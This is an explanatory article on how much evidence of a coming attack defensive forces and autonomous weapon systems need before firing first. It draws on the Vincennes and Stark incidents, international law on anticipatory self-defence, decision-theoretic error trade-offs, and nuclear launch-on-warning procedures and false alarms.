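# Thresholds for preemptive force in autonomous defensive military systems

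## What a threshold for preemptive force is

The threshold for preemptive force is the amount of evidence of a coming attack that armed forces defending a ship, a base or a country need before they fire first. International law defines it in general terms, and military orders define it more narrowly. The people who configure weapons and warning systems then turn it into ranges, speeds and default responses. The more of the detecting and firing a machine does by itself, the more the decision to fire depends on choices people made before any attacker appeared.

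On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield with both military and civilian traffic, and flew towards the ship. Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system, tracked the aircraft accurately but could not identify its type, and the crew designated it "unidentified assumed hostile". It approached at five to six miles a minute and did not answer radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). A missile launch from the aircraft would have confirmed that it was hostile, but by then the ship would have lost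 much of its chance to defend itself.

A year earlier, in the same waters, the crew of the frigate USS Stark had held their fire while tracking an Iraqi Mirage fighter. They knew the aircraft was Iraqi but misjudged its pilot's intent. They assumed it would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles, although a Mirage could fire Exocet anti-ship missiles from 38. The fighter turned towards the ship when it was 30 miles away. Less than five minutes later two Exocets had hit, and 37 sailors died, according to the 1987 investigation report that the U.S. Navy (2018) supplied under a freedom-of-information request.

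The Stark's crew missed a real attack, and the Vincennes's crew acted on a false alarm. With the same sensors and the same time to decide, requiring more evidence before firing leads to fewer mistaken firings but more missed attacks, and requiring less does the opposite. Better sensors or more time can reduce both errors.

### Force before, and during, an attack

Preemptive force, in its general sense, is force used before the other side's attack has begun. Anticipatory self-defence is preemptive force against an attack that is imminent, meaning close or certain enough to justify acting first. How close it must be has long been disputed, and much of the dispute is about a formula from the Caroline affair of 1837. Preventive force is used against a threat that is not yet imminent. Interception means stopping an attack after its launch and before it lands, so it is not preemptive.

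Lawyers define "pre-emptive" force in different ways. Deeks (2015), in *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, reserves the term for a middle category, force against a tangible course of action that the victim expects to turn into an attack shortly. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic uses "preempting" for force against attacks that are already imminent, according to a Middle East Eye report published after Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025.

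The vocabulary reflects a disagreement about Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words to rule out any force before an attack. Others hold that a state may act to avert an imminent attack, a view that Wilmshurst (2005) called "widely, though not universally, accepted" in a set of principles for the London institute Chatham House. Even a strict reading of the Charter can allow a state to use force before it is hit. According to a paper from Japan's Ministry of Defense, Yoram Dinstein rejects anticipatory self-defence but holds that once an attack is certainly in progress, the victim need not wait for the bombs to fall or even for the shooting to start. He calls this "interceptive self-defence", and it allows force somewhat earlier than interception in the ordinary sense.

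### Four stages of an attack

How early a force acts is easier to see if one asks how far the attacker has got.

1. Holding the capability: the other side has, or is building, a weapon that could do the harm. Israel struck at this stage when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Other states condemned the raid, in part, Deeks writes, because they did not believe the nuclear programme had ripened into a threat to use force.
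2. Preparing: the other side masses troops or readies missiles. In 1967 Israel attacked Egypt's air force after Egypt had massed forces on the border and closed the Straits of Tiran, and a number of scholars treat this as the classic case of anticipatory self-defence.
3. Approaching: an aircraft, boat or drone closes on the target without having fired. Both the Vincennes and the Stark faced their decision here.
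4. A weapon in flight: the attacker has launched, and the defender has seconds or minutes to intercept.

Further down this list, the evidence is generally better, but there is less time to use it. Calling a system "defensive" does not settle where on the list it acts. Phalanx, the radar-directed gun that many warships carry as a last defence, is meant chiefly for missiles in flight. Aegis can also direct missiles against those, but on the Vincennes it was used in a decision about an approaching aircraft. At the stage of preparations, contractors working with American special forces have reportedly tested software for predicting Taliban attacks, which Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, cite as an early sign of machines entering decisions on the use of force. AI systems also contribute to the intelligence analysis that governments use to judge what weapons a rival holds.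 An official could truthfully describe all these systems as protective, so a commander could move from the fourth stage to the second, and greatly change the threshold, under the same mandate.

### Law, orders and settings

Three layers set the threshold. Each leaves something open, and the people who work at the layer below have to close it.

The top layer is the law on resort to force, which governs when a state may use force at all. A UN panel stated the test in 2004, in a passage quoted by Deeks: the attack must be imminent, no other means would deflect it, and the response must be proportionate. None of these conditions specifies a number of minutes or a level of probability. A government has to decide what they mean for a frigate in the Gulf through the middle layer, the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and how forces may use force.

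American rules of engagement allow force against a hostile act, which is an attack under way, and against hostile intent, which is the threat of an imminent attack. After the attack on the USS Stark, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules stressing that they could respond before being shot at. The captain still had to decide whether an aircraft on a given heading showed hostile intent.

The bottom layer holds the machine settings and the fixed procedures around them: the range at which an alarm sounds, the speeds and headings that raise a contact's threat ranking, and whether a gun stands by or fires automatically. Terms left open in the layers above must be given exact meanings here. Unlike a captain, who can look at an unusual case and change his mind, a setting applies to unusual and ordinary cases alike, based on the judgement of whoever chose it, perhaps months earlier.

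The lowest layer can prevent the use of force that the upper two permit. Law and orders both allowed the Stark to fire. The Navy inquiry, as quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, found the ship's rules of engagement sufficient for it to defend itself "without absorbing the first hit". But its close-in gun was in stand-by, and nobody was at the weapons-control position when the attack run began. The officer in charge gave little or no credence to the possibility of an attack, so permission to fire at some probability of attack was of no use. Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 similar missions in nine months, and American commanders in the Gulf worried more about mines.

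On the Vincennes, by contrast, the default was to assume that an unidentified contact was hostile. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the Department of Defense investigation and thought that one of the crew's worst errors, identifying the airliner as an F-14 fighter, had probably made little difference. Without it, the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was clearing the captain of blame, so his view of what would have happened deserves some caution, but it shows how much a default designation can matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported Crowe's statement that the captain, Rogers, never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. By that point Rogers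 needed proof to hold fire, whereas a threshold is usually understood as the proof needed to shoot.

American policy explicitly links the layers for autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. It also calls for developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, not as achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The policy therefore allows for some unintended engagements and leaves others to set the acceptable rate.

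### Weighing the two errors

Decision theory gives a simple rule for where the threshold should lie. Let p be the probability that a contact is attacking, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed attack. Firing is a mistake when there is no attack, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Holding fire is a mistake when the attack is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when the second figure exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

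p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed attack is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. A commander who applies the rule correctly and fires at contacts exactly at the 10% threshold will be wrong nine times in ten, or 99 times in 100 if the threshold is 1%.

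The harm an error would do depends on the target as well as on what the force is defending. In February 2026 an F-35C fighter from the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln shot down an Iranian Shahed-139 drone that was flying towards the ship in the Arabian Sea. U.S. Central Command said the drone had "unclear intent" and had kept coming "despite de-escalatory measures" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In TWZ's *F-35 From USS Abraham Lincoln Shoots Down Iranian Drone*, a spokesman called the shot self-defence but did not claim that an attack was under way. Because the drone had nobody aboard, a mistake would have destroyed an aircraft and raised the risk of a clash at a tense moment, but it would not have killed passengers, as shooting down an airliner would. Under the formula, this smaller harm justifies firing on weaker evidence. It also suggests that forces will shoot earlier as more of the craft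 approaching them are uncrewed, provided they do not underrate the political consequences of being wrong.

The people who set the two costs are seldom neutral, because a missed attack harms the commander's own crew, while a false alarm mostly harms strangers. For states, a large enough C_miss pushes the threshold towards zero, so the mere possibility of a nuclear attack would permit force on slight suspicion. Much of the argument for acting early against weapons of mass destruction follows this reasoning. Deeks points out that missing such an attack would be extremely harmful, but that its likelihood is also particularly hard to judge. The narrow version of anticipatory self-defence rejects this calculation and requires a state to be virtually certain when, where and by whom it will be attacked, whatever the stakes. One of the main disputes in the field is whether the imminence requirement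 should stay fixed in this way or loosen as the possible harm grows.

The formula has gaps even when everyone agrees on how bad each outcome would be. It takes p as given, although a sound estimate has to reflect how rare real attacks are as well as how alarming the contact looks. It assumes that firing always stops the attack. It includes only firing now or never firing, although the usual alternative to firing now is to wait.

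The legal scholar Matthew Waxman argues, in a passage that Deeks quotes, that requiring a specific attack to be imminent reduces mistakes, because by then the adversary is more likely to have exposed its true intentions. But waiting can also make it too late to stop the attack. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed attack does 9, and a contact has a 20% chance of being hostile. That is twice the threshold, so the formula favours firing, with an expected harm of 0.8. Now suppose that waiting one more minute would reveal for certain what the contact is, but that if it is hostile, the delay brings a chance q that the defence fails. The expected harm of waiting is 0.2 × q × 9, or 1.8q. This is below 0.8 if q is under about 44%, in which case the commander should wait even though the probability of attack is already double the threshold.

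A good last line of defence therefore lets a commander wait longer before firing. If a close-in gun would stop eight missiles in ten, holding fire against a real attacker does on average a fifth of the harm it otherwise would. The ratio of 9 falls to 1.8, and the threshold for shooting at an approaching aircraft rises from 10% to about 36%. Rogers had little room to wait, because he needed to fire before the contact came close enough to launch. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report that it was descending, which was wrong, and his decision. Some lawyers build the same consideration into the law by allowing a state to act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself effectively against an enemy with the intent and the capacity to attack.

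The formula also treats the other side's behavior as independent of the defender's. An opponent may be running the same calculation, and may read preparations for preemptive force as preparations for attack. When one side lowers its threshold, it therefore gives the other a reason to raise its estimate of p. Each state could then strike first because it expects the other to do so, which is one reason some lawyers would rather keep the clear threshold of an actual armed attack.

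### How much the machine decides

Systems differ in how much of this calculation they automate. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radars on its own, arguably fits this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Whoever launches the Harpy has already decided that a radar signal will count as evidence, and nobody reviews that decision before the drone strikes.

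An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon that its operator can watch and stop. Phalanx in its automatic mode is a familiar example. The threshold is still in the settings. If the operator does nothing, because the situation is confusing or time runs out, the gun fires. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, so it holds fire if the operator does nothing. When there is very little time, this difference in the default may matter more than having a human at the console.

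A decision-support system assesses a situation or recommends an action, while a human decides. The software for predicting Taliban attacks is an example. It provides something like an estimate of p and leaves the threshold to its users, who remain what Erskine and Miller call the "final arbiters" of the use of force. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer who acts on every red warning is in effect using the threshold the designers chose for displaying red.

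The hardware does not always show whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as carrying out the whole mission with an operator "on the loop" who can step in. In 2023 its chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision on each target. Just Security takes this to mean that forces were using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. They could switch to autonomous use by changing their procedures, without modifying the drone.

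## 1837 to 1986: when international law allowed force before an attack

### The Caroline and Webster's formula

In December 1837, rebels who had failed to overthrow the British colonial government of Upper Canada, now part of Ontario, occupied Navy Island in the Niagara River. American sympathisers sent them men and supplies on an American steamboat, the Caroline. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia crossed the river to the boat's American mooring, drove off the crew, set the boat on fire and let the current carry it towards Niagara Falls. One American died in the raid.

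The legal argument that lawyers still quote began three years later, when American authorities arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian sheriff who had boasted of taking part in the raid, and charged him with murder. Britain demanded his release, arguing that he had acted under orders and that the Crown was responsible. A jury later acquitted him. In April 1841 the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, setting out what Britain would have to prove. He repeated the test in August 1842 to Lord Ashburton, a special British envoy. The necessity of self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", as quoted in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World* (Lubell, 2014).

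Webster's letters contain four conditions: force must be necessary for defence, the danger must be immediate, there must be no alternative, and the force must be proportionate to the need. He told Fox that to justify this raid under these conditions, Britain would have to show that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough.

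Ashburton accepted the test and argued that the raid had passed it. He wrote that the raiders had expected to find the Caroline at Navy Island, on the British side, and discovered only on the way that it lay at the American shore. This defence is awkward because an officer who finds his target in a foreign country and decides to carry on has had at least a moment for deliberation. According to Deeks, the political scientist Michael Doyle has observed that virtually no use of force in history meets Webster's conditions. Webster and Ashburton never agreed on whether the raid met them. Ashburton expressed regret that Britain had not apologised at the time, and Webster let the matter drop.

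Some scholars doubt that the letters stated a rule about anticipatory self-defence. Yoram Dinstein points out that the Caroline was already ferrying men and supplies to a rebellion in progress, so the British were not anticipating anything. Ian Brownlie objected that the law of the 1840s was too different to serve as a guide. States could then go to war for almost any reason, so there was no general ban on force to which Webster could define an exception. He was limiting what one country could do on the territory of another with which it was at peace.

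Both objections are persuasive as history, but much of the formula's authority comes from how later lawyers used it. In 1946 the tribunal at Nuremberg applied it to Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. The judges found that no landing had been imminent and that Germany had at most meant to prevent an Allied occupation "at some future date".

### The Charter's ban and its exception

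The UN Charter of 1945 introduced the general ban on force. Article 2(4) bars members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter has only two explicit exceptions (O'Meara, 2022, *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*). One is force that the Security Council has authorised. The other is self-defence, which Article 51 preserves as an "inherent right" "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately, and may continue until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

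On the restrictive reading, a state has no right of self-defence until an attack has occurred, even if one is about to happen. Josef Kunz wrote in 1947 that an "imminent" attack "does not suffice", and Brownlie, Louis Henkin and Philip Jessup also took this side. The structure of the Charter supports them. Self-defence is an exception to a ban, which is a reason to read it narrowly, and the Charter assigns *threats* to the peace to the Security Council. If every state could use force against the threats it perceived, much of that arrangement would be pointless. In practice, an attack that has happened is also much easier to verify than a prediction of one. The drawback of the restrictive reading is that the victim may have to suffer the first attack, which is a great deal to ask of a small country, or of any country facing nuclear weapons.

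The wider reading of Article 51 relies on the word "inherent". The drafters wrote that nothing in the Charter should "impair" the inherent right of self-defence, which suggests that they were preserving an existing right. Derek Bowett argued in 1958 that this right covered action against an imminent danger and that Article 51 had not taken it away. Supporters cite the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals' use of the Caroline test as evidence of the law before 1945. They read "if an armed attack occurs" as describing the usual case without excluding others. The American judge Stephen Schwebel later pointed out that the drafters had not written "if, and only if". Supporters also doubt that any government able to stop an attack would wait for it.

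The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, accepted part of this argument in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*. The judges held that Article 51 makes sense only if a customary right of self-defence exists alongside the Charter. The Charter does not define an armed attack, for example, and the rule that the response must be proportionate comes from custom. But the judges also thought that the Charter had "confirmed and influenced" the content of the customary right. A treaty can narrow a right without ending it, so the word "inherent" cannot by itself show that the right of 1842 was intact after 1945.

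### Interceptive self-defence

Dinstein's interceptive self-defence lies between these readings. He argues that an armed attack begins when the attacker commits itself in an apparently irrevocable way. In his example, the Japanese carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 had sailed in late November. If the American navy had sunk them on the way, he argues, it would have been responding to an attack that had already begun.

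Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats force of this kind as uncontroversial because the attack has started, even if it has done no damage. Even Brownlie conceded that a state may sometimes respond to apparently offensive operations that have not yet resulted in an attack, so Dinstein's position is closer to the restrictive camp's than the labels imply.

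Dinstein's test depends on what the attacker has already done rather than on what it is about to do, which is the basis of the Caroline test. That should make the evidence firmer, and it does for a missile in flight, but this is less clear for ships at sea. The Japanese fleet had orders to turn back if the negotiations in Washington succeeded, so the attack could still have been called off for days. An American officer tracking the carriers would have seen their heading but would have had to infer their intent, much as the captain of the Vincennes did with an aircraft.

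### Two Israeli strikes

Lawyers most often test these readings against Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 and its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981.

| Reading | What must be true before a state uses force | Egypt, 1967 | Osirak, 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | An armed attack has begun | Lawful only if Egypt's blockade or troop movements were already an armed attack | Not self-defence |
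| Interceptive | The attacker has committed itself | Lawful if Egypt's measures, taken together, showed commitment | Not self-defence |
| Older customary right | An attack is imminent and nothing else will stop it | Lawful if an Egyptian attack was imminent | Not self-defence |

The readings differ in the 1967 column, so states' reactions to that case matter. Israel met little criticism in the Security Council or the General Assembly, and Soviet drafts condemning it failed in both. Thomas Franck, whose account Lubell cites, concluded that most states saw Israel as acting against an imminent attack and found this acceptable.

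Israel itself, however, claimed that Egypt had started the war. Its representatives first told the Council that Egyptian forces had moved against Israel, and later argued that closing the Straits of Tiran had been an act of war. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that when a state defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within an existing rule, it tends to confirm that rule. By this standard, Israel's plea supports the restrictive reading at least as much as the wider one. The other governments' silence is hard to interpret. Some may have accepted Israel's account of who moved first, some may have thought its fear reasonable, and some may not have wanted to take sides.

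Dinstein classes Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as interceptive self-defence. He admits that no single Egyptian step may have been an armed attack, but concludes from the expulsion of UN peacekeepers, the blockade and the massing of troops together that Egypt was bent on war. This stretches his own test, because massed troops can still go home. If a state can be "committed" while it is still preparing, interceptive self-defence is hard to distinguish from the anticipatory self-defence he rejects.

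Iraq was not about to attack when Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. Israel argued that the reactor would soon start operating, after which bombing it would spread radioactive fallout, so the deadline was for Israel's own opportunity to strike. The British representative, almost quoting Webster, replied that there had been "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence". When the Israeli representative quoted the British jurist Humphrey Waldock in support of anticipatory action, his Iraqi counterpart pointed out that he had left out Waldock's condition that the attack be imminent.

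Mexico objected on the restrictive view that a state cannot plead self-defence where no armed attack has taken place, while the United States said only that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. On 19 June 1981 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the Osirak raid as a "clear violation of the Charter". The Council also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, considered Iraq entitled to redress, and called on Israel to place its nuclear facilities under international safeguards. The resolution did not mention imminence, so governments that disagreed about anticipatory self-defence could all vote for it. The vote is good evidence that preventive force was unlawful in 1981, but it does not help decide between the three readings, because the raid was unlawful under all of them.

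### How grave an attack must be

In *Nicaragua*, the United States claimed collective self-defence to justify arming and training the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and mining Nicaraguan harbours. It argued that Nicaragua was supplying rebels in El Salvador. The Court rejected the claim, holding that only "the most grave forms" of force are armed attacks and that supplying rebels with weapons is not an armed attack. A raid by armed bands qualifies if its "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack, rather than a "mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out.

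The plea also failed on other grounds. A state that wants others to defend it must declare that it has suffered an armed attack and ask for help, but El Salvador did so publicly only in August 1984, years after the American operations began. The operations were also unnecessary, because they started months after the Salvadoran government had repelled the rebels' main offensive.

The judges did not discuss how the gravity requirement affects preemptive force, but if a state may not invoke self-defence after a minor clash, it can hardly do so before one. A state claiming anticipatory self-defence would therefore have to show that the expected attack was both imminent and serious. The United States avoids this problem because, as Roscini notes, it treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as the same thing. This gives its forces a much lower threshold for self-defence in small encounters at sea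 or in the air.

The Court expressed "no view" on whether a state may respond to an imminent attack, because both sides had argued only about attacks that had allegedly already happened. It again declined to address the question in 2005, in a case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

### Proving it afterwards

Evidence was central to the International Court of Justice's *Case concerning Oil Platforms* (2003), which arose from the same Gulf conflict as the attack on the Stark and the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later American warships attacked two Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988 the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine, and four days later American forces destroyed more platforms in a larger operation that also sank Iranian warships. The United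 States called both responses self-defence.

The judges held that the United States had the burden of proof and had not met it, so they did not have to decide whether Iran or Iraq had fired the missile. The satellite pictures of the alleged launch sites were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer had seen a missile pass overhead, but he gave his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the missile's bearing. The evidence about the mine was better, since other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those on mines from an Iranian ship. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

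The judges were equally strict about necessity. The United States had asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging what its security required under a 1955 treaty with Iran. According to the full judgment, reproduced by the case-law database WorldCourts, the judges answered that the requirement that self-defence be necessary is "strict and objective" and leaves no room for discretion. They noted that the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on shipping, but never about military activity on the platforms. American forces had also hit one platform as a "target of opportunity", which did not suggest that they had considered its destruction necessary beforehand. The judges also found the 1988 operation too large a response to one damaged ship on which nobody had died.

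Iran still lost its claim for compensation, because the attacks had not interrupted any trade between the two countries that the 1955 treaty protected. The judges could have reached that result without ruling on self-defence. *The Oil Platforms Case*, a legal commentary, criticises both their decision to rule on it and their treatment of it. Even so, the judgment is the Court's most detailed account of what a state must be able to show after using force.

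Showing this would be even harder for a state that strikes first. The United States could at least point to a damaged tanker and a damaged frigate. If preemptive force works, the attack never happens, and the proof that it was coming may be lost with the aircraft or missiles that would have carried it out. The state is then left with evidence of intentions, which is usually weaker than physical evidence such as a serial number.

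### How probable, how soon, judged by whom

None of these texts and rulings contains a probability. Grotius, the Dutch jurist, wrote in 1625 that the danger must be "immediate and certain", and Dinstein's requirement of irrevocable commitment comes close to that. "Imminent" has no legal definition, and Lubell shows that one dictionary defines it as "about to happen" and another as "likely to happen very soon". The judges in *Oil Platforms* did not say how strong the evidence had to be, and one of them, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised this omission in a separate opinion. Under the arithmetic of the two errors, firing can be justified at a 10% probability of attack, but a court that was not persuaded by "highly suggestive" evidence would hardly accept so low a probability.

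There is also no agreement on how soon an attack must be expected for it to count as imminent. Webster's word "instant" suggests minutes or hours. In 1997, in a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over dams on the Danube, the Court held that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Lubell warns against applying this to self-defence, because engineers can measure a risk to a river more reliably than a government can guess an enemy's intentions. After 2001 several governments nevertheless argued that imminence should depend on more than the time left before an attack. O'Meara thinks that without a common definition of imminence it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, to assess whether force used before an attack is lawful.

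On paper, the law is clearer about who decides whether a state acted in self-defence. At Nuremberg, Germany argued that it alone could judge whether it had needed to act, and the tribunal answered that a claim of self-defence must ultimately be open to investigation and adjudication. Under Article 51, too, the state acts first and the Security Council reviews afterwards. But any of the five permanent members can veto Council action, and the Court can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States refused to take part in the merits phase of *Nicaragua* and, after losing, vetoed a Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment.

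## From the 1950s: nuclear warning and launching before impact

A government that believes nuclear missiles are flying towards it has minutes to judge the evidence, and no later ruling could undo a mistake. From the late 1950s, American planners settled as much of the decision as they could in advance by designing sensors, command-post procedures and war-plan options. One result was launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental group that publishes declassified records. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" only for a launch after the attack had been confirmed.

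Launch on warning starts a nuclear war if the warning is false. When the warning is correct, the launch is not preemptive force, because the attack has already begun. On timing alone, it would pass Dinstein's test of irrevocable commitment.

### The argument over launching on warning

Land-based missiles stand in silos whose positions the enemy knows, so a surprise attack could destroy many of them on the ground. In 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser, briefed President Eisenhower on infrared sensors that could detect an attack early enough for American missiles to launch before Soviet ones arrived. A missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be called back after a false alarm, and staff of the National Security Council questioned whether the United States would ever fire one solely on information from a warning system. According to a witness, Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, told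 an Air Force general that the country would never launch on warning while he was in office, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive.

The Air Force deployed infrared warning satellites in the early 1970s, and by the end of the decade the Carter administration had put launch under attack into the nuclear war plan. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, had argued in 1970 that the possibility of such a launch would deter the Soviet Union, since an attacker gains little by hitting silos that may be empty. In 1979 William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, argued that an American reply would likewise hit Soviet silos that had already fired. He also thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that an attack was under way. The Reagan administration directed that the United States should not rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but should leave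 Soviet planners unsure whether it would happen.

Formally, the president could still wait. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, later said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted" (quoted in Blair 2018, *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*). In Butler's account, the military built procedures that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. This comes close to threshold drift, a change in what triggers force in practice without an open decision to change the rule.

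Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wanted to abolish launch on warning and the silo-based missiles that encourage it. Missile submarines can hide for months, so a president who relied on them could wait to see whether an alarm was real. The best reply is that an attack might disable American command and control, which IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, lists among the reasons for prompt use. Surviving submarines are of little use if nobody can send them an order. Blair accepted that the command system was vulnerable and wanted to spend money on protecting it first.

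### From a satellite to a launch order

A missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, and about 15 from a nearby submarine. The steps below have to fit into that time. The sensor description comes from a Senate report, Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, and the other times come from Blair.

| Step | What happens | Time |
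|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites register the heat of the rocket motors, then radars track the missiles | Satellites shortly after launch, radars some minutes later |
| Assessment | Warning crews judge whether North America is under attack | Within 3 minutes of the first sensor reports |
| Briefing | The head of Strategic Command, SAC's successor, explains the options to the president | As little as 30 seconds |
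| Decision | The president chooses an option, or chooses to wait | 6 minutes or less |
| Order | The Pentagon checks the president's code and transmits the order | About 2 minutes |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Silos: a little over 1 minute. Submarines: about 15 minutes after the president's order |

Estimates vary on how long the president would have to decide whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on nuclear command puts it at less than 10 minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to rule out a false alarm and launch the missiles. Any time the crews spend checking a warning reduces the time the president has to decide how to respond.

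In 1980 the assessment step was a series of conference calls between NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that runs the warning system, and the command posts at SAC and the Pentagon. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" to look at any odd reading. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last step was a "missile attack conference" with the president. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four threat assessment conferences took place in that period, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

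The process now starts earlier. More countries test more missiles, often without notice. Blair writes that officers have several times told presidents about ambiguous threats in progress, which did not happen even in the close calls of the Cold War. Strategic Command sometimes starts the procedure before an attack is confirmed, or even before a missile is launched. This gives the president more time but worse evidence, because the officers are then judging preparations instead of missiles in flight.

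### Two kinds of sensor

The main safeguard against a false alarm is the requirement that two kinds of sensor detect the attack. Engineers call this dual phenomenology because the sensors measure different physical effects, with satellites detecting heat and radars detecting solid objects. Some natural events resemble the heat of a rocket motor, and in 1960 echoes from the moon caused a radar in Greenland to report a missile attack, but a single event is unlikely to trigger false alarms in both kinds of sensor. The rule specifies no probability of attack, but it works as a threshold because it effectively requires a much higher probability than a single alarm can establish.

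An illustrative calculation, with invented figures, shows how much higher. Suppose the odds of an attack at a given moment are 1 in 100,000, and each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time. An alarm multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two rates:

0.99 / 0.001 = 990

After one alarm, the odds of an attack are 990 to 100,000, a probability of about 1%. The probability is low because attacks are so rare that even an accurate sensor produces far more false alarms than true ones. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 9.8 to 1, or 91%. But if one fault would set off both alarms, the second adds no information and the probability stays at about 1%.

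A small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of a second sensor, and the designers may not know that the weakness exists. If only one false alarm in a hundred comes from a fault that affects both sensors, the probability that an attack is real after two alarms is about 47%. If one in ten does, the probability is about 9%.

The result also depends on the starting odds, which no sensor can measure. If a crisis made officers put the odds at 1 in 1,000, a single alarm would raise them to about 50%. Leaders are therefore most likely to believe a false alarm when relations are bad. Even 91% means being wrong about one time in eleven, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each of the two errors would do.

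### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. In March 1980 Soviet submarines fired four missiles during training, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. Those missiles were real, so a second sensor could have confirmed the launch but might not have shown where the missile was going.

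On 9 November 1979, simulated attack data entered NORAD's live warning computers and looked like a mass attack, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing office of Congress. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault. He left open whether a person, the computer or both had caused it, although newspapers had reported that someone loaded the wrong tape. Checking the sensors directly exposed the false alarm, because they were reporting no launches. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site.

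The date of one well-known night-time telephone call is less certain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then 2,200, and called again to cancel the alarm just before Brzezinski was to ring the president. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the call to 9 November. Blair, who heard the story from Brzezinski, attributes the false alarm to a defective chip, which fits June 1980 better.

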